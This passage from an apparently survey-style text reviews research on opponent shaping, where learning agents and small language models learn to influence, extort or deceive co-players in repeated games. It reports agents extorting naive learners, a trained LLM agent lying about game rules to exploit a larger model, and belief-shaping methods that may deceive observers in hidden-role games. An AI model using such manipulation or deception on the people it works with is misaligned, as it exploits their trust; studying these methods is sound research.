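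In Chicken, M-FOS lost to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. After a single update, LOLA tended to commit to driving straight, while M-FOS had to begin with a random policy. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its first policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. A good model of how a co-player learns may therefore be of little use to an agent if the co-player has already committed to a policy.

M-FOS also did well in the Coin Game, where its only input was the record of play. It scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each.

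To the naive learner, M-FOS looks like a partner that reciprocated consistently for many episodes and then began to defect. The switch to defection was part of M-FOS's strategy, as it was for the optimizer in Deng and colleagues' example. If the naive learner started modeling M-FOS as a learner and attributed the defections to learning, its model would still be wrong.

### Forecasting where the co-player is heading

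Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent less freedom. In their method, Meta-MAPG, an agent chooses only its starting policy. Both agents then take ordinary gradient steps, and training searches for a starting policy that leads to good outcomes for the agent as both learn. The gradient for this search has three parts, which cover the starting policy's direct effect on the payoff, its effect on the agent's own later policies, and its effect on the co-player's later policies.

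An earlier method, Meta-PG, lacked the last part. It allowed for a changing co-player but treated the change as something the agent could not affect. Kim and colleagues use a game to show how badly this can go wrong. The agent picks a number x, the opponent picks y, the agent earns xy and the opponent loses the same amount. Both then take one gradient step of size 0.75. If the opponent starts at y = 1, the agent's payoff after the step is as follows.

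| Agent's starting x | Agent after the step | Opponent after the step | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.29 (influence counted) | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1.33 (influence ignored) | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that ignores its influence on its opponent keeps raising x to take advantage of the opponent's positive y. But a higher x makes the opponent lower y. Once x passes 0.29, further training makes the agent worse off, and if the agent tried to explain why y fell, it would have to look for a cause other than itself.

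In the prisoner's dilemma, Meta-MAPG agents cooperated in the first episode and later took advantage of the co-player's cooperation. Agents trained by the other methods defected from the start, and their co-players soon did the same. Meta-MAPG needs the co-player's parameters during training. When Kim and colleagues made the agent infer them from observed moves, its results got worse but were still better than Meta-PG's. In a task where two agents jointly control a running robot and share one reward, accounting for the agent's influence on its teammate made little difference, because the teammate was already changing in ways that helped the agent.

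Unlike M-FOS, LILI, the method introduced in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), forecasts the other agent's strategy. One network compresses the agent's record of an episode into eight numbers that represent the strategy the other agent will follow in the next. The agent isn't told what that strategy is, so a second network learns to predict from these numbers what will happen to the agent in the next episode, including its rewards. The numbers are useful for this only if they capture how the other agent will behave. The agent then chooses its moves using this forecast. Because its training rewards it for results across many episodes, it can also learn to bring about strategies that suit it.

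Xie and colleagues tested LILI in air hockey between two robot arms, a striker and a blocker. The striker always shot away from the place where the blocker had last blocked. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18 percent of shots, and one trained by an ordinary method that does not represent strategies stopped 44 percent. A blocker trained with LILI stopped 91 percent of the last 100 shots. The blocker received a bonus for blocks on the left, and the striker aimed left 41 percent of the time against LILI. Against a version that forecast the striker's strategy without trying to influence it, the striker aimed at all three areas equally often.

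The striker changes its behavior in response to experience, but by a simple rule that uses only the last episode. Xie and colleagues concede that their assumption of predictable strategies may not hold when the other agent uses reinforcement learning. Predicting accurately where the next shot will go also doesn't explain why the striker changes its aim. A hostile striker and a practice machine that varies its shots for the robot's benefit could follow the same rule, and the eight numbers would be the same for both.

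### One move among sixteen games

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues returned to the single-network design and found that earlier methods miscounted the effect of the agent's moves. Their method, COALA-PG, is unrelated to the similarly named COLA.

The problem arises because real learners rarely update after one game. A single game is too noisy, so a learner plays a batch of games in parallel, averages what it has learned from them and then makes one update. If a batch contains B games, a move by the agent changes the rest of the game in which it is made. It also changes the co-player's next update, but only by 1/B as much as if the co-player had played that game alone. That update then changes how the co-player plays in all B games.

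Suppose B is 16 and a cooperative move lowers the agent's score in the current game by 1 point. Suppose also that the move would raise the agent's later score by 5 points if the co-player learned from this game alone. Because the co-player averages over 16 games, the move raises the agent's later score by only 5/16, or 0.31 points, but it does so in every game. Per game, the agent loses 1/16, or 0.06 points, and gains 0.31, so it should cooperate.

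An ordinary policy gradient method follows each game separately. It sees a cost of 1 and a later gain of 0.31 in the same game, and so it teaches the agent to defect. M-FOS averages the later gains over all the games but still counts the present cost in full, so it makes the same comparison and reaches the same wrong conclusion. The error grows with the size of the batch. (Lu and colleagues did not describe how M-FOS deals with batches, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed this from the published code.)

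COALA-PG puts the two effects on the same scale. Let s again be the direction of change that makes a given move more likely. The gradient is the average, over many runs, of

Σ over all games and moves of s × (1/B) × (payoff in the rest of this episode of this game + payoff in all later episodes of all B games)

Meulemans and colleagues proved that the formula is correct on average. It contains no derivative of the co-player's update, because the agent measures how the co-player changed instead of calculating the change. The formula sums the contributions of the B games instead of averaging them, because each contribution is only about 1/B in size and averaging would make the signal vanish in large batches.

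### How two extortioners come to cooperate

A better gradient makes an agent better at shaping naive learners, and an agent that shapes them well extorts them. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this with exact gradients, even for agents that began as pure defectors. But when two agents trained this way then learned against each other, their extortion policies became cooperative.

The earlier example of A and B shows why. When two copies of the extorting A play each other, any cooperation dies out, because each copy repays cooperation with probability 0.6 and always answers defection with defection. The chance that a cooperative move starts a chain of ten cooperative replies is only 0.6 percent. Two agents that would each draw full cooperation from a naive learner therefore soon get stuck in mutual defection.

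If player 1 now cooperates unprovoked at a small rate e, each such move starts a chain of replies. Counting the first move, player 1 makes on average 1 + 0.36 + 0.13 + …, or 1.56 cooperative moves per chain, and loses 1 point for each. Player 2 makes 0.6 + 0.22 + …, or 0.94, and each gives player 1 2 points. Player 1 therefore gains about 0.31e per round. The same calculation for other rates of reciprocation gives the following results.

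| Both repay with probability | Player 1's moves per chain | Player 2's moves per chain | Player 1's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.19 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 0.94 | +0.31 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 2.22 | +1.67 |

Unprovoked cooperation benefits a player only if the other player reciprocates more than half of it. An extortioner has to meet the same threshold to keep a naive learner cooperating. Training against naive learners therefore pushes both players into the range where each gains by cooperating with the other. If the probability of reciprocation were 0.4, player 1 would lose about 0.24e, and neither player would start cooperating.

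The effect of the extra cooperation depends on how the players offer it. If they forgive defections, they weaken each other's incentive to cooperate. Once both forgive with probability 0.1, the gain is gone, and they cooperate in only 20 percent of rounds. If they instead cooperate on the opening move and repay cooperation more often, the incentive grows, and they end up at tit-for-tat. Each repayment is itself an extra cooperative move, and the table shows how quickly such moves become more valuable as repayment rises.

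Meulemans and colleagues observed something similar in agents that started close to unconditional defection and learned in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents. These agents quickly learned to reciprocate cooperation because doing so let them shape the naive learners. Only later did they become more willing to open with cooperation, and then cooperation between them rose sharply.

A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. No agent in such a group sees another learn during play, so none discovers that repaying cooperation would make a co-player more cooperative. In a mixed group, learning-aware agents discover this by playing against naive learners, and the presence of other learning-aware agents makes extortion unprofitable. Even tit-for-tat was not quite stable in the mixed group, since agents could shape naive learners faster by deviating from it, but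 the policies they arrived at still cooperated fully with each other.

The same two influences explain when LOLA agents cooperate and when they stop. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined learner stays close to the real co-player, which is itself trying to extort, so the agent is pushed both toward extortion and away from it. If it looks 20 steps ahead, the imagined learner has moved far from the real one, and only the push toward extortion remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated with few look-ahead steps and earned low payoffs with many. Two far-sighted agents would look hostile in a record of their play, but each was waiting for the other to give in rather than defecting unconditionally. When a new naive learner met one of these far-sighted policies,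 the policy drew it into unfair cooperation.

As with LOLA, neither extortioner needs an opinion of the other for this to happen. If player 2 did form one, it might mistake player 1's changed behavior for growing goodwill, but player 1's aims have not changed since it was extorting naive learners.

### Results from sampled play

The results so far used exact gradients. For tests with sampled play, Meulemans and colleagues gave the agents a network that retains the whole history of moves across episodes. The prisoner's dilemma ran for 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and naive learners updated after each episode from a batch of 16 games. The naive learners' networks had the same design but received only the current episode's moves.

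When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than agents trained by the other methods. They defected little in the early episodes and exploited the naive learners' cooperation toward the end. M-FOS and Meta-MAPG had produced similar early cooperation in previous experiments. In this test, however, the M-FOS agents defected from the first episode. Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where M-FOS had done very well, used exact payoffs, so M-FOS did not have to weigh noisy batches.

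In the mixed group, agents met a naive learner 75 percent of the time and another learning-aware agent otherwise. COALA-PG agents learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with each other. Agents trained with M-FOS or an ordinary policy gradient learned to defect against each other. LOLA agents also learned to cooperate, but they needed access to their co-players' parameters.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained a group of COALA-PG agents, M-FOS agents and naive learners. Each kind of learning-aware agent faced only naive learners and agents of the other kind. In this game a pair's average payoff equals its rate of cooperation, because each payoff is 2 points higher than the one used above. The COALA-PG agents earned 0.850 per round and the M-FOS agents 0.853, so about 85 percent of moves were cooperative. M-FOS agents had earned close to zero when they met only each other and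 naive learners, so the change of opponents accounts for their higher payoff.

The mixed group also provides indirect evidence about what the agents infer. COALA-PG agents treated naive learners differently from agents like themselves without being told which they faced, so they must have detected the difference from their co-players' moves. This amounts to judging whether a co-player's policy is changing during play, which is part of what an agent needs to avoid mistaking learning for betrayal. But Meulemans and colleagues measured payoffs and behavior, not the judgment itself, and both kinds of co-player had the same goal, a high payoff for themselves.

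The clean-up game is harder because cooperation takes a series of coordinated moves. Two agents move around a five-by-four grid with an orchard along one side and a river along the other. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. Dirt appears in the river with a probability of 0.35 per step. When the river is clean, a new apple appears at every step if there is room for one. The probability falls to two thirds with one patch of dirt, one third with two, and zero with three or more. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the other. An agent can also zap its neighbor, which usually freezes the neighbor for five steps.

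Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners earned more than agents trained with M-FOS or an ordinary policy gradient. The COALA-PG agents led the naive learners to zap less often and do most of the cleaning. The naive learners also earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples for both. When COALA-PG agents from a mixed group played each other, they zapped even less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by the other methods.

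The exploited side can thus benefit from meeting a shaper, as the naive learner did with LOLA. M-FOS, however, left some of its co-players worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned −2.14 against M-FOS and −1.98 against another naive learner. In the Coin Game, the PPO learner scored −24.62 against M-FOS and 4.25 against another PPO learner.

### Learners the agents have not met

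These methods no longer need a formula for how the co-player learns, but they need many co-players to train against. In the prisoner's dilemma, each COALA-PG agent trained against naive learners faced 128 of them in each of 3,000 training rounds, 384,000 in total, and followed each one as it learned. These learners all used the same algorithm and step size. A simulation can supply this many co-players, but a firm or person cannot keep restarting a real rival to see how else it might have learned.

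The methods of Lu and Meulemans also assume that one side updates faster than the other. A naive learner makes 20 updates for each update to a COALA-PG agent's network, and 100 for each update to an M-FOS agent's. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to test COALA-PG against LOLA for this reason. A LOLA agent learns as quickly as a naive one, so the COALA-PG agent would repeatedly see the LOLA agent's whole course of learning, while the LOLA agent would never see the COALA-PG agent learn. They expect that LOLA would be extorted. An agent's role as learner or shaper therefore depends partly on whether it updates faster or slower than the other, and the methods don't cover two agents that update at the same pace.

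None of the four studies of M-FOS, Meta-MAPG, LILI and COALA-PG reports testing a trained agent against a learning rule that was absent from its training. Two come close. In one, Kim and colleagues paired Meta-MAPG agents with co-players that learned by the same gradient rule as those in training but started from markedly different policies. The agents' total reward fell from 13.77 to 11.12, still well above the 7.60 that Meta-PG agents earned in the same test.

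Xie and colleagues tested their air hockey robot against an expert human. The version of LILI without influence blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the robot trained by the ordinary method. However, the human used the same strategy as the robot striker, aiming away from the last block. The full version, which is meant to influence its opponent, was too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed against human shots because they were less precise than a robot's.

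It is therefore an open question whether an agent with a learned model misreads unfamiliar learners less often than a LOLA agent does, and there are reasons to doubt it. Suppose an agent has trained only on harmless learners, such as the B of the earlier example, and then meets the spiteful B, whose cooperation keeps falling when A forgives less. The agent has never seen a learner respond this way, and its training has not prepared it to conclude that this one wants something else, so it will do whatever its network happens to produce for an unfamiliar history.

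Training an agent with both harmless and spiteful learners might help, because it would get higher payoffs by telling them apart. Only the harmless ones can be brought back to cooperation. The agent might then learn to forgive less and watch what happens, as A did. But training would reward it for its payoff, not for judging correctly, so it would learn to distinguish aims only where doing so raises its payoff. In the games with payoffs that Lu, Kim and Meulemans used, all the co-players were trying to raise their own rewards, so the agents never had to make this distinction.

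## Experiments with sequence models and language models

M-FOS and COALA-PG require one side to update its policy much more often than the other. Weis and colleagues tried to remove this requirement. Their agents use a sequence model, a neural network that reads a history step by step and predicts what comes next. Each agent bases its choices on the whole episode so far, so it can adapt to its co-player without any change to the network's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

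### Agents that don't know whom they face

The game is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns 1 point per round and mutual defection 0, both 2 points more than in the table at the start. An agent plays half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a memory-one policy whose five probabilities of cooperating are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent gets no label showing which kind of co-player it has.

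Weis and colleagues tried two training algorithms. A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, makes an action more likely when it leads to a better result than expected. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), repeats a cycle 30 times:

1. A sequence model learns to predict the next action, observation and reward from recorded games. The first record holds 200,000 games between random memory-one policies.
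2. In new games, the agent takes the model's prediction of its own next action as its default policy. It then simulates the next 15 rounds inside the model to estimate Q, the total reward that would follow each action.
3. It multiplies each action's default probability by exp(0.01 × Q), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and picks an action accordingly.
4. The new games join the record, and a fresh model trains on all of it.

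If defecting seems to earn 10 points more than cooperating over the simulated rounds, the odds of defecting rise by only about 10 percent. The next model learns from games that already reflect this shift, so small changes can accumulate.

With both algorithms, the agents converged to cooperation. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues trained them only against other learning agents, or kept the varied pool but revealed the co-player's identity at the start of each episode. The identity label listed a memory-one policy's log-probabilities of cooperating and defecting, and was all zeros for a learning agent.

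### The route to cooperation in stages

To find out why the varied pool mattered, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random memory-one policies. When they tested it against particular fixed policies, the agent moved to the best response within the episode.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted during each episode, and the new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation its best reply while keeping the larger share of the payoff. The extorting PPI agent earned about 0.9 points per round. An A2C agent trained against a frozen A2C agent earned about 1.25, as much as a player would get by cooperating three quarters of the time with an opponent that always cooperated. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether the A2C agent was better at extortion or its opponent was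 easier to exploit.

In the third stage, two extortioners trained against each other. Within an episode, each pressured the other into cooperating more, and the weight updates then reinforced this change, much as in the mutual extortion that Meulemans and colleagues described. The PPI agents became cooperative. Pairs of A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, so this result is less certain than the main one.

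The full mixed training combines these pressures. Early in training, agents of both kinds tried to extort their learning co-players at the start of an episode, and cooperation rose as the episode went on. The agents mostly defected against memory-one policies that did not reciprocate.

### What the identity result shows

An agent that is given a memory-one policy's probabilities can choose the best reply immediately. It doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so its co-player has no adaptation to shape. The label also lets the agent learn a separate way of playing against learners, which are labeled with a row of zeros. Training against learners may then have the same effect as training without the varied pool, which also ended in defection.

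The result supports the claim that having to infer the co-player's policy helped produce cooperation. It does not show that the cooperating agents recognized learning. The agents with labels had perfect information on exactly that point, because a row of zeros always meant a learning agent, and they defected anyway. (They did not know how that agent currently behaved.)

An agent can also distinguish the two kinds of co-player without any concept of learning. Suppose that, late in training, a learning co-player always continues mutual cooperation. A random memory-one policy from the pool continues it ten times in a row with an average probability of 1/11. After seeing ten continuations, an agent that started with even odds should be 92 percent sure that it faces a learner, even though both players made the same moves in every round.

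Neither agent's weights change during an episode, so a learning co-player is, strictly speaking, a fixed policy with a long memory during that episode. A fixed-policy model that takes the whole history into account could describe it perfectly. The co-player's weights do change between episodes, but the agent's inputs do not include earlier episodes, so it cannot observe the change.

Weis and colleagues measured rewards and cooperation, but not what the agents inferred about each other. PPI agents forecast their co-players' moves, so one could compare those forecasts with later play. This would show whether an agent expected a change in play, but not whether it attributed the change to learning or to new aims. The memory-one policies had no aims, and every learner was trained to raise its own reward.

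### Shaping a language model through its training

The networks in these experiments were small. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could come to cooperate in the same way, since they also learn in context and train on varied behavior. The first experiments on shaping between language models, however, used a co-player that learns by updating its weights. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

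The naive learner's prompt contains the payoffs and both players' last moves. The model answers with a single letter, such as C or D, and writes no reasoning. After an episode of 20 rounds, PPO adjusts a small set of added weights to raise the learner's own payoff. Only these weight changes carry information from earlier episodes into later ones.

The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of each outcome, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count continues through five episodes, so the shaper has indirect evidence of how its co-player is changing. The shaper's weights change only after the fifth episode, to raise its total payoff over all five. Neither prompt mentions that the co-player is learning.

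Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the trained pairs in five games. In the stag hunt, both players earn 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, and hunting hares is safer. The cooperative dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper alone receives 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
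|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. The players' payoffs therefore imply that the shaper defected while the learner cooperated in at least 96 percent of rounds. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

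The learner would have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting. In matching pennies, it could have broken even by tossing a coin. It may have done neither because this kind of learner discovers a better action only by trying it, and its policy had become too predictable for that. The results may therefore reflect the learner's weakness as much as the shaper's skill.

The shaper's extra information was not enough to explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners the outcome counts for the current episode, the pair still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to gain an advantage, scoring 2.60 points against 1.38, but the result reversed to 1.00 against 3.00 when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's actions. The change of letters had altered how likely the untrained model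 was to swerve, which determined which learner gave way, whereas the shaper won with both sets of letters.

The cooperative dilemma shows that the same method can help a co-player when the shaper has different aims. Full altruism worked less well. When the shaper's reward was the sum of both payoffs, the game's equilibrium had the shaper cooperating and the learner defecting. The naive learner cannot judge these aims, because its prompt doesn't show the shaper's earlier conduct and its training depends only on which letter earned more. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured payoffs and how often each outcome occurred.

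### Training language models to reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model learns to raise its own reward, destroys cooperation and made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, the simplified successor to LOQA, which needs the co-player's rewards only during training.

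Advantage Alignment adds a term for reciprocity to ordinary reinforcement learning. When the strength of this term was set to zero, all the runs became greedy. When it was set too high, agents could raise their training score by making themselves worse off, because the method multiplies the two players' advantages and the product of two negative numbers is positive.

The hardest of their three games is Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their demands. They do best together by being honest and giving every coin to the player who values it more,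 which earns each of them 50 points per round on average. If both always demand all ten coins, they average 27.5 points each.

Piche and colleagues compared their agents with greedy agents and with cooperators that they had trained to maximize the sum of both rewards. The table shows average payoffs over eight training runs.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
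| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The trained agents lost little to greedy co-players. In the sample games Piche and colleagues show, an agent responds to a greedy demand with one of its own and cooperates again after its co-player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent loses only the opening round to a program that always defects.

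Piche and colleagues describe the agents as partly exploitative toward unconditional cooperators. However, their averages include two runs, out of eight, that produced greedy agents. If those two earned what greedy agents normally earn from cooperators, the other six averaged about 43 points and their co-players about 44, which means those six did not exploit cooperators. In a second game, where players divide three kinds of items without messages, the same calculation gives about 131 to 114, so even the successful agents seem to have taken advantage of their co-players' generosity.

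In a more demanding test, Piche and colleagues froze one model and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to lie about which hand beats which, and the larger model accepted the false claims. Against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent learned to cooperate, because playing greedily no longer earned it more.

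This resembles the invented example, in which A could restore B's cooperation by forgiving less. The trained agent's response does not depend on why its co-player defected. A short punishment limits what the agent loses to a hostile co-player, and the return to cooperation avoids a lasting conflict with one that was only experimenting. An agent with this policy can do well without determining whether its co-player was learning or betraying it, and Piche and colleagues tested only how well it did. Their success also doesn't yet extend to other models. When they trained Olmo3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down into malformed output.

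### When the co-player learns by changing its beliefs

In the methods above, the co-player's learning changes its policy. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, model it as a change of belief about the agent. They study hidden-role games, in which some players secretly work against the others and everyone tries to infer who is on which side. An observer starts with a probability for each role that the agent might have. After each action, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

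new probability of a role ∝ old probability × chance that a player with that role would have taken the action

Suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be loyal or a spy. A loyal player supports a given mission with probability 0.8, and a spy does so with probability 0.4. After one act of support, the observer's probability that the agent is a spy falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after three it is 1/9.

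Sane and colleagues' method, D-BOS, forecasts the observers' beliefs k steps ahead. A second network estimates how good those beliefs would be for the agent, and the gradient then shifts the agent toward actions that lead to more favorable beliefs. LOLA calculates its influence on a co-player's parameters in the same way. D-BOS has no built-in preference for honesty or deception, so whether the agent reveals or hides its role depends on the game's rewards.

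The observer in this model can mistake learning for hostility, because it assumes that each role always plays the same way. Suppose a loyal player learns from experience to support missions only 40 percent of the time. After the player supports four missions and refuses to support six, an observer that began with even odds would put the probability that this player is a spy at 98 percent.

D-BOS can also misjudge the observer. The agent has to estimate what the observer knows about the agent's own situation, since the same action may look innocent or suspicious depending on the circumstances. Let ε be the largest resulting error in the logarithm of an action's probability, over all roles and steps. Sane and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with the right idea of the observer's belief, then after k steps

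total error in the forecast belief ≤ 2kε

The total error is the sum of the errors in the probabilities of all the roles. With ε = 0.1, meaning that the estimated chances of an action are off by about 10 percent, the bound is 0.2 after one step, 0.6 after three and 1.0 after five. After ten steps it reaches 2, the largest error possible, and no longer excludes anything. (The bound is cautious. With two roles, the error can't exceed half of it.)

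A second bound covers the error in the direction of learning. Part of it grows with the square of k, and the bound also grows as the observer becomes more certain. If the lowest probability the observer gives any role falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound becomes a hundred times larger. Sane and colleagues infer that shaping is most reliable early, while observers are still undecided.

Neither bound covers an observer that learns by a different rule. Suppose the observer in the example gives each observation only half the weight Bayes' rule requires. After three acts of support, the agent forecasts that the observer suspects it with a probability of 11 percent, but the true figure is 26 percent. The bound would imply a perfect forecast, because the agent knows exactly what the observer sees and ε is therefore zero.

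Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS in three hidden-role games. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, one team moves around a map trying to kill a general before another team can rescue him. The third game is a version of the Coin Game with three observers and one shaper, whose hidden role is either altruistic or selfish. The table gives win rates in the first two games, with standard errors. "Shared view" means the agent assumes every observer sees what it sees, and "separate views" means it estimates each observer's view.

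| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 |
| Fixed reward for deception | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 |
| D-BOS, shared view, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 |
| D-BOS, shared view, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 |
| D-BOS, shared view, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| D-BOS, separate views, k = 1 | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – |
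| D-BOS, separate views, k = 3 | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |

Shaping produces clear gains only with separate views in Avalon, where the agent may benefit from deceiving some players and signaling to others. With a shared view, the best result in Rescue-the-General is twice the win rate without shaping, but the difference is smaller than its standard error.

Sane and colleagues attribute the drop at k = 5 in Rescue-the-General to accumulating belief errors, which is consistent with their bound. But with a shared view, the win rate in Avalon hardly changed between k = 3 and k = 5, and in the Coin Game, k = 5 gave the best average return, though with a large standard error.

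Win rates can't show whether D-BOS forecasts beliefs correctly. D-BOS uses the agent's own estimate of what observers believe, and the real observers are networks that need not follow Bayes' rule. The observers also trained alongside the agent, so the results may not apply to unfamiliar players.

### Asking language models about their co-players

Researchers can test language models more directly by asking them why a co-player's behavior changed. They could also tell some models that the co-player is learning and withhold this from others. No known study has done either, so there is no measurement of how often language models mistake a co-player's learning for betrayal.

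*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes opponents with fixed strategies so that their adaptation cannot confound the comparison between models. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes an instruction to look for patterns and lists tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection as possibilities. This wording encourages the model to sort its co-player into a fixed category, though it also allows for more complex patterns.

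A common way of scoring adaptation also ignores why a player defected. *SODE* (2026) takes a model's rate of cooperation after mutual cooperation, subtracts its rate after its co-player has exploited it, and treats a low result as a failure to respond to betrayal. An agent that never forgave a defection would get the highest score, 1. The version of A that won back B's cooperation by forgiving one defection in five would get 0.8.

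Other studies do collect judgments, but about different things. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), models state after each joint round how much of the credit or blame belongs to them. These judgments concern responsibility for a single result, and a change in the partner's behavior would need a separate question. *TriEx* (2026) comes closer by recording how models' profiles of other players develop during repeated play and comparing them with the players' behavior. However, a profile can describe behavior accurately and still be wrong about its cause.

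The closest example of a false accusation comes from an experiment by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, in which a reasoning model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection. In round 17 of one game, the model's written reasoning began with the correct hypothesis, that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat. Within the first 6 percent of the text, it had switched to the idea that the opponent was trying to punish or exploit it. The model abandoned the correct explanation and defected.

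## Inferring a learner's aims from how its behavior changes

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behavior. The usual methods assume that the agent has finished learning and behaves almost optimally, so they can give a badly wrong answer when a co-player is still learning.

Take B from the invented example, whose cooperation slid from 0.9 to 0.7 while A forgave defections with probability f = 0.6. B cooperated 80 percent of the time on average. Suppose A treats 0.8 as B's settled policy and asks how much weight, c, B gives to A's payoff on top of its own. More cooperation by B changes B's own payoff at the rate 1 − 2f and A's payoff at the rate 1 + f, so it changes B's objective at the rate

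(1 − 2f) + c(1 + f)

With f = 0.6, this rate is −0.2 + 1.6c. A player with a settled policy between "never" and "always" must be indifferent to small changes, so the rate must be zero and c must be 0.125. If A assumes B's policy is settled, it would credit B with slight goodwill, and would conclude the same about any co-player with the same average. A can correct this error by noticing that B's cooperation is falling, which means the rate is negative and c is below 0.125.

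### Telling a selfish learner from a hostile one

The slide doesn't show how far below 0.125 the weight lies. A hostile B, which cares only about minimizing A's payoff, changes its cooperation at the rate −(1 + f).

| A's forgiveness | Selfish B | Hostile B |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| f = 0.2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |

A can tell a selfish B from a hostile one as it did with the spiteful B in the earlier example. At f = 0.6, a hostile B with one eighth of the selfish B's step size declines in exactly the same way. When A cuts f to 0.2, only the selfish B recovers.

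A milder cut makes the test finer but slower. At f = 0.2, B's cooperation rises whenever c is above −0.5, so a B that counts each point A loses as a gain of 0.4 points for itself would pass as selfish. At f = 0.4 the threshold is −0.14, and the same B would fail. A selfish B, however, recovers only a third as fast at f = 0.4 as at f = 0.2.

A selfish B can also fail the test for reasons that have nothing to do with its aims:

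- **It learns slowly.** With a step size of 0.01, B's cooperation rises only from 0.70 to 0.76 in ten steps. If A compares 20 moves from before the cut with 20 moves from after those ten steps, it will see no increase about 40 percent of the time.
- **It has a long memory.** If B estimates A's forgiveness from A's last 100 replies to a defection, it keeps cooperating less until 25 of those replies come from after the cut.
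- **It explores.** A B that notices the change may defect several times in a row just to find out how A now responds.

The test works only on a co-player that follows its gradient, because a hostile B that plans ahead could cheat by cooperating until A stops protecting itself.

### Inverting a policy improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) pose the general problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior while it is still improving. They point out that a learner can be more informative than an expert, because its mistakes and corrections show what to avoid as well as what to do.

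Their method assumes that the learner makes "soft" improvements. Let π₁ and π₂ be its policies before and after an update, and let Q₁(s, a) be the long-run value of action a in situation s if the learner went on using π₁. This value includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, with weight α. The new policy is then

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α)

The logarithm of the new probabilities thus gives the values of the actions, up to a constant for each situation. Taking out the part of the value that comes from later moves leaves the reward:

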